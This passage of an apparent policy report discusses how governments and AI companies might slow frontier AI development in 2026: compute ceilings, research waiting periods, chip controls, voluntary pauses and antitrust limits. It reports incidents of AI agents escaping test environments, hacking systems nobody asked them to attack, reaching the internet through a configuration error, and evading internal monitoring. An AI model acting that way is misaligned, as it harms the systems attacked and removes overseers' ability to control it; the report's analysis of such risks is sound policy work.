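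Legislators agreed to the Act's strict rules at the beginning and set a timetable for applying them, so those rules did not depend on the milder ones gaining support. A timetable also favours enforcement, because the rules take effect unless opponents pass an amendment to stop them. Opponents managed this for the rules on high-risk uses but not for the rules on models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's new powers would not cover the tests in which these incidents happened, and the EU would need another law to regulate them.

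### Did incidents matter more than earlier rules?

The timing in the United States strongly suggests that incidents, rather than earlier rules, led to stricter ones. The June order came less than two months after Mythos appeared, and the accord followed a series of hacking incidents. Europe's reported investigations also concern those incidents. The first rules also fit this explanation. The 2023 commitments came eight months after ChatGPT was released, and the European Parliament added duties for the models behind chatbots that same year. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models.

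Earlier rules could have contributed indirectly by revealing incidents. SB 53 had required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026. But Anthropic itself announced the restrictions on Mythos, and Basu credits the New York Times with revealing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to test its models before release, though it would almost certainly have tested Mythos anyway under its own safety policy.

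Incidents explain the timing of government action better than its content. Europe and the United States faced the same models and much the same hacking. European officials could consider fines because a law already provided for them, while President Trump asked six companies for promises. The comparison is imperfect because the developers are mostly American and Trump opposes heavy regulation, so he might have chosen promises even if he had stronger powers.

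The suspension of Fable 5 also shows that a government can act harshly without an AI law. But its power over exports was badly suited to the problem. Its attempt to stop foreigners from using the model cut off Americans as well and, according to Mowshowitz, permanently damaged relations with allies.

### What survived the repeal

The most durable product of the 2023 measures was the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Biden administration announced within days of the executive order. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI and shifted its attention from safety to security. Companies had little reason to demand its abolition because its agreements were voluntary, and its staff had skills that the new administration also wanted. Kelley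 (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the Great American AI Act would write existing programmes into law, which would make them harder for a president to abolish.

Reporting channels fared worse. The Congressional Research Service noted that the early testing agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier developers. The compulsory federal reports would have covered every company above the threshold and its plans for future training. After the repeal, the government lost its regular record of who was training what, the information it would most need to enforce a limit on training. State incident reports replace only part of that record.

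Some definitions outlasted the order that introduced them. SB 53 uses the order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and Anthropic's draft bill then borrowed SB 53's damage threshold. Copying saves legislators time, but it spreads numbers that may be outdated or that suited a different purpose. Meanwhile, the federal government has replaced its public compute threshold with a classified test of cyber capabilities, which state legislators cannot see and so cannot copy.

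## How could development be slowed, and how much time would that buy?

No law adopted by December 2026 limits how quickly an American frontier developer may improve its models, so nobody has been able to measure the effect of such a limit. The available estimates come from arithmetic, computer models of AI research, and the experience of Chinese developers who cannot get all the chips they want.

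### What half speed would mean

One measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At this pace they would reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to 7.2 months, they would reach only about 86 hours by then, and 270 hours a year later.

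Halving the speed of development therefore delays the danger by more the further away it is, while a six-month pause in which nothing improves always delays it by six months.

| Time horizon at which models become dangerous | Months until then at today's pace | Months gained by half speed | Months gained by a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 10 times today's | 12 | 12 | 6 |
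| 100 times today's | 24 | 24 | 6 |

The slowdown is the better choice if the danger is at more than about 3.2 times today's level. A government that waits until the danger is close would gain little from slowing development and would need to stop it. These figures assume a steady doubling time, so if AI is speeding up its own development, the danger is nearer than the second column shows.

### A ceiling on training

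Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Barnett uses as his model, governments would first locate the world's AI chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not.

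The 16-chip limit makes more sense given how slowly someone with a single hidden cluster of that size could break the rules. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows, so nobody could legally train a model on that scale again. President Biden's reporting threshold was a hundred times the ceiling.

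People could in principle keep using existing models during a pause on training, but the tools for telling training from ordinary use inside a data centre are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. People would then lose models they already use.

A fixed ceiling also weakens as algorithms improve, and the estimates of that improvement Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a capability needs *R* times the ceiling today, and that requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the capability comes within the ceiling after log *R* / log *g* years.

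| Computation the capability needs today | Comes within the ceiling if the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the ceiling | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 27 times the ceiling | 3 years | 10 months |
| 1,000 times the ceiling | 6.3 years | 20 months |

Making the ceiling ten times stricter adds only 2.1 years at the low rate and seven months at the high one. Slowing algorithmic progress can add more time. For a capability that requires 27 times the ceiling, reducing the annual improvement from 60-fold to 3-fold would add more than two years. This is why the agreement also limits research.

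Governments could instead keep lowering the ceiling. To offset improvements in algorithms, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in about four years at the low rate, or just over one year at the high rate. By then the ban would cover training runs that a small cluster can finish in a week.

The historical rates may be too high for a world with a ceiling, because researchers made those improvements while training runs were growing. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks some better algorithms may emerge only at larger scales (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). If so, progress could be much slower once training runs stopped growing, and a ceiling might last longer than the table indicates, though nobody knows how much longer.

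### Keeping the newest model out of research

The "speed limit" that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would impose a waiting period on any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, rather than restrict the size of training runs. For the first 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use the model to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Its staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

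The proposal targets a process that has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

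If AI caused all of the acceleration, banning all use of AI in research would roughly halve today's pace. A waiting period would slow development less, since researchers could still use the previous model.

How much less useful an older model is depends on how fast models are improving. If AI's usefulness in research doubles every year, a two-month-old model is only about 11 percent less useful than the newest one, so a two-month wait slows the developer only slightly. If usefulness doubles every two months, the older model is half as useful. The same rule therefore has little effect now but would have a much larger one if self-improvement takes off, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor.

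The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a computer model of how AI research might accelerate. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) use it to estimate the effect of waiting periods. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two other members of the group, proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that may be used to make models more capable.

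| Limit | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
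| 15 percent cap on capability research | The intelligence explosion | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

These estimates are not independent, and Lifland describes his as the middle of a very wide range. He generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

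To enforce their cap, Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computation for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. If it had 100,000 chips, the cap would cut the number used for capability research from 64,000 to 15,000, and the company could use the rest for customers or safety research.

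Because the cap is a share, it would allow more research as the company grew. If the company doubled its chips every year, it would again have 64,000 chips doing capability research after about two years. Without the cap, it would have more than four times as many. Larsen and Dean also admit that capability research is hard to define. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

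The cap has two political advantages. Customers would receive more computing power, so unlike most limits on development, the cap would have beneficiaries who notice it. Companies could also start with the audited disclosures, which restrict nothing but would make a later cap much quicker to write and enforce. The disclosures would be a better first step towards a slowdown than a published safety plan.

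A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period helps more in the long run, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). The article recommends using both, but considers them close enough in value that if one proves much more feasible, advocates should push for that one.

### Limiting the supply of chips

Governments can also slow a developer by limiting its access to chips, as the United States already does to Chinese companies. In November 2026 it extended its controls to some data centres outside China, where Chinese developers had been using chips they could not import. As a result, the time between Moonshot AI's releases could stretch from the usual six months to 12 months or longer, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November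 but may not appear until 2027.

This is useful evidence that a shortage of computing power slows a developer, but so far it consists of forecasts made in the month the rule took effect. A company may also delay releasing a finished model because it has too few chips to serve its customers.

Over a longer period, a severe shortage of chips has evidently left Chinese developers months behind, not years. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Yet *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

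One likely reason is that Chinese companies can learn from the leaders. They train models on the output of American ones (distillation) and may also steal algorithms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, infer that slower American development would also slow China, because there would be less to copy or steal. A chip shortage might also hurt the leading developer more than it hurts Chinese companies, since the leader has nobody to copy.

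Smuggling is another reason. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is around a million chips.

Most companies at the frontier are American, so to slow them, the US government would have to restrict chip sales at home. Even a complete halt in sales would take time to have much effect, because developers would keep the chips they already own.

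### Requiring safety work before each step

Another of Amodei's proposals would set capability thresholds and prevent a developer from training or using a model beyond them until its safety and security had improved to match. This is appealing because the restriction would last only as long as it was needed. The rule would cause no delay if safety work kept up, but it could stop development indefinitely if that work failed.

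The difficulty is deciding when a model is safe enough. An auditor can count chips but has no comparable way to measure safety, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will dispute any close decision. Lifland prefers caps on research computation for now, partly because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous training, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks of their own products.

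METR's experience at Anthropic also suggests that even when assessors have excellent access, the public has to take the decision on trust if the company can redact the assessors' best evidence.

### Slowing down or stopping

A slowdown has the advantage that officials can adjust it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening the curve in an epidemic, with development going faster when institutions are coping and slower when they are not. He considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position.

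Lifland would pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. A pause is also simpler to define than a partial slowdown, because nobody has to work out what half speed is. Choosing the right speed may be just as hard as choosing the right moment to stop.

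Opponents of a pause also worry about an overhang, which is progress that builds up during the pause and arrives all at once afterwards. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years. During that time, companies double their chips every year, and researchers make algorithms three times as efficient every year. The first run after the pause could then use 4 times as many chips and algorithms 9 times as efficient, equivalent to 36 times the computation of the last run before the pause. People would get one large jump when they might have had several smaller ones, with time to find the problems in each.

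Anthropic's delay is a small example of how much lost time a company can make up. It moved the main training run for its next model from November to January at the earliest, while research continued. Lifland estimates that postponing the run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The size of an overhang depends on what the pause covers. In the example above, limits on research that stopped algorithms from improving would reduce the jump from 36-fold to 4-fold, and a freeze on new chips would remove the rest. Even without these limits, less progress would build up if Davidson is right that researchers need larger training runs to find some of the better algorithms. Governments could also end the pause by raising the ceiling gradually, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend based on their model.

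So the overhang objection is strong against a pause that covers only large training runs, but much weaker against the plan Scher and colleagues propose. Their plan is far harder to adopt, though, because it also restricts researchers and chip owners. A gradual restart would be difficult too, because after two years of waiting, companies with data centres full of idle chips would lobby hard to use them all at once.

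### What the time would be for

Amodei wants slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic is using its six-week delay to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). In September, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would provide about four extra months.

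Others doubt that even two years would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence. Larsen and Dean would use the year their cap might gain to set up a more durable policy. Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions until development was safe, potentially for decades. A measure that Amodei thinks gains plenty of time may therefore seem almost worthless to them, even if they all agree on how many months it would gain.

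Safety research also needs computing power, which a developer can provide without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered these risks by at most one more percentage point.

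In this model, extra chips for safety research achieve nearly everything that a delay would add. But the starting probabilities and the rate at which computation produces useful safety knowledge are both assumptions. If safety research is short of good ideas rather than chips, extra time would matter more. The public would also notice Gan's approach more, because customers would get less computing power, while under Larsen and Dean's cap they could get more.

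## Will companies slow down without a law?

No law required Anthropic to adopt its 14-day wait. By December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily postponed training and held back finished models. But these delays lasted days or weeks, and either company could have changed its mind at any point.

### From a dropped pledge to a call for slower progress

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building powerful AI was so simple that someone would always use it. If companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop them.

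Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself a month later. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A new version, released on 24 February, dropped that promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, so Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If every competitor reasoned the same way, no company would slow down.

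The mood changed in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

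The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its request was therefore for option-preserving measures. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics complained that the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. That complaint is fair when applied to Amodei, who runs a company, but less fair to the ordinary employees who signed, because they can stop only their own work.

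Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had.

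His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with matters such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The January objection about authoritarian countries still applies to the other two, but Amodei now thinks a coordinated slowdown could gain time without the United States losing its lead.

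Other executives responded within days. Altman called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, and Elon Musk of xAI also supported the proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but that parts of the plan needed another look. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was less enthusiastic. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that he backed independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, and did not want a handful of organisations to control it.

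### What the companies stopped

Much less happened than the executives endorsed.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | To strengthen monitoring and security |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
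| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September, with no end date | The model did not meet the company's safety standard |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | From November to January at the earliest | To improve safeguards |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, with no end date | To let safety and security catch up |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | To slow recursive self-improvement |

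OpenAI's August pause applied only to reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This stage usually follows pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from text and other data. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, that the largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

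OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a misbehaving agent could keep going for up to an hour after detection. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, less than four weeks before Amodei's essay appeared.

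OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Altman had already talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, Siddiqui reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), but OpenAI stopped alone. It later restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models, this time with no internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, and in November it said the pause had ended on 1 October. If both dates are right, OpenAI told the public three weeks after the pause ended.

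Companies can face a trade-off between what customers want and safety. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, which customers want, against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. However, the article offers guidelines and describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards.

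Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security failures. They may also have cost the company less than it appears, because chips that are not training a model can often serve customers, and OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

Anthropic's training delay is better evidence that a company will slow down without an accident forcing it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei insists no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A Reuters story in The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal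 deployment of one frontier model. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that the company will reassign over 100 more engineers to safety and replace some outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal.

The release pause in the headline of Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, is a limit on deployment. Customers notice it most, but it does little to slow development if Anthropic's own researchers can still use the unreleased models.

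### Embedded evaluators at work

Amodei promised evaluators the same access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, and the right to publish without the company's editorial control (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic agreed to such an arrangement with METR in October.

In an October review, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Anthropic can still redact METR's evidence, which limits METR's editorial independence.

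The clearest case of outsiders changing a company's behaviour is at OpenAI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its internal agents. They reported in October that agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways and that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run of a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers' visit was temporary, whereas Altman promised permanent access in September.

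Companies can also choose who examines them. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The decision became public the same week Amodei asked for more outside scrutiny.

### The cost of slowing down alone

Suppose two developers have equally good models whose time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured. If one developer stops improving its model for *d* months, the other's model will have a time horizon 2^(*d*/3.6) times as long.

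| Progress lost | Rival's time horizon, compared with the slower developer's |
|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 2 percent longer |
| 6 weeks | 30 percent longer |
| 6 months | 3.2 times as long |
| 1 year | 10 times as long |

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would set its progress back by only two or three days, which puts it near the top of the table. A year's delay, which many safety researchers would consider modest, is at the bottom. Unsurprisingly, companies have volunteered for the first and not the second. Similarly, Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted one of 14 days for Anthropic.

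Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company prefers a joint slowdown to a race but will race whatever the others do, because racing puts it ahead if they slow down and keeps it from falling behind if they don't. Only a penalty for racing would then help. But a company frightened enough of its own models might be happy to slow down if it could be sure its rivals were doing the same. In that case, reliable verification might be enough, and embedded evaluators could provide some of it.

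In his theory of a "Race to the Top", Amodei assumes that companies often copy each other's good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Altman's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators fits this theory. But accepting evaluators is a small burden compared with a delay, so whether competitors copy the 14-day wait will be a better test. By 5 December, they had had less than a week to do so.

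Investors are another obstacle. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and the Reuters story in The Straits Times links the short waiting period to investors' pressure for new models. The share price gives little sign that they mind a short delay. It was up about 8 percent, at $98.85, on the morning of Amodei's announcement, after dipping below the $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading proves very little, and investors might react differently to a delay that cost a year's sales.

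Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This gives the board some legal protection if it chooses to slow down, but does not require it to.

### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Under American antitrust law, a company may delay its own models for as long as it likes, copy a competitor's delay, or join competitors in asking Congress for a law. Competitors risk violating antitrust law when they agree with one another to delay. If Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to postpone their next model by six months, customers would get fewer products and the companies would compete less, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

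Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

Cooperation carries less antitrust risk when it does not limit what companies sell. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) discusses joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, and worries that fear of investigation may deter companies from cooperating even when it would clearly do good. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

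Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both have a point, because OpenAI can monitor its own training without anyone's permission, but the second step of Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, which companies would have to agree on.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI. This may be hard to prove, because praising a rival's essay is not obviously an agreement and the companies did not all slow down afterwards. But even a weak lawsuit can make executives more careful about what they say to each other, since a court can order them to hand over their messages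 and a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damages.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on an exemption for AI companies. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky partly because companies could use safety talks as cover for an agreement that mainly protected their profits. Guidance carries less of that risk and is quicker to issue, but it would only describe how regulators intended to apply the law and would not stop private customers from suing. Guidance might therefore be enough for companies that want to share test results, while a joint cap on training would probably need an act of Congress. If Congress were willing to act, it could impose the cap itself.

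### Critics of company-led pacing

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the AI industry should not regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. Pay is also a problem for voluntary evaluators. If they earn what Anthropic's engineers earn, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

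METR's blunt review in October suggests that evaluators have not yet become lenient, but Karpf worries about what happens over several years, and a few months of evidence can't settle that. Amodei has since moved some way towards Karpf's position. In his November essay, he proposes making embedded evaluators compulsory and having a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation audit companies' risk assessments.

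Others think pacing would protect the leading firms. Rod Trent writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Costly compulsory audits could plausibly have this effect, but what Anthropic has done voluntarily is much less likely to, because a leader that postpones its own training gives everyone else a chance to catch up.

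The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a harsher statement, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic dropped in February. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

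Amodei answers this sort of criticism by saying that a leading company has more power to improve everyone else's behaviour. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If the company came to believe that AI could not be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". OpenAI similarly promises to slow or stop when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and points out that it has done so before.

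In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore give up some speed without losing all its influence.

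Promises to stop also let each company decide when to do so. Anthropic's original scaling policy at least described the conditions for stopping in advance, but the company withdrew it when competition made it too hard to keep. OpenAI has a better record of stopping, but its two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total.

### No slowdown in the models so far

Companies have continued to release models since September. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, but GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 before it announced its release pause.

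Measured capabilities haven't slowed either. METR put the longest time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is an average of one doubling every 4.2 months, and METR's latest estimate is faster, at one every 3.6 months. The two figures come from partly different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress is speeding up.

It is too early to learn much from these numbers about Anthropic's recent steps. Models public in November had probably finished most of their training before the company delayed its next run, and the waiting period affects only later models. OpenAI's pauses began earlier, but 25 days of partial interruption would be hard to detect in a trend with so few data points. If Anthropic's delay has a visible effect, it will probably be a gap between its releases in 2027. Even then, outsiders would need the evaluators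 to tell them whether Anthropic had slowed down or was just not releasing its best models.

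## Could governments impose a slowdown in the near term?

Companies have slowed down only briefly, partly because each one fears its rivals and partly because antitrust law discourages them from agreeing on longer delays. A government could solve both problems by ordering every developer in its territory to slow down. In the United States, the order could come from the president, Congress or a court. A lasting slowdown would probably also need China's cooperation.

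### A president who wants to win

President Trump could act fastest. In June his administration used a single export control directive to force two Anthropic models off the market without a vote in Congress. But that directive restricted access to finished models, and existing law may not let a president limit training across the industry. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), said it was uncertain whether there is any legal mechanism to compel a slowdown.

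Trump has not sought a slowdown. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He had also dismissed the danger as a "hoax" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). A week later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser, has refused to officially back a slowdown.

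Trump's tone softened later in the autumn. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

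These statements are more consistent than they look, because Trump will accept safeguards that do little harm to the United States' position in a race with China, and a slowdown is the one measure certain to do some. He might change his mind after a serious incident, but nobody can predict when that would happen.

### What the new Congress could pass

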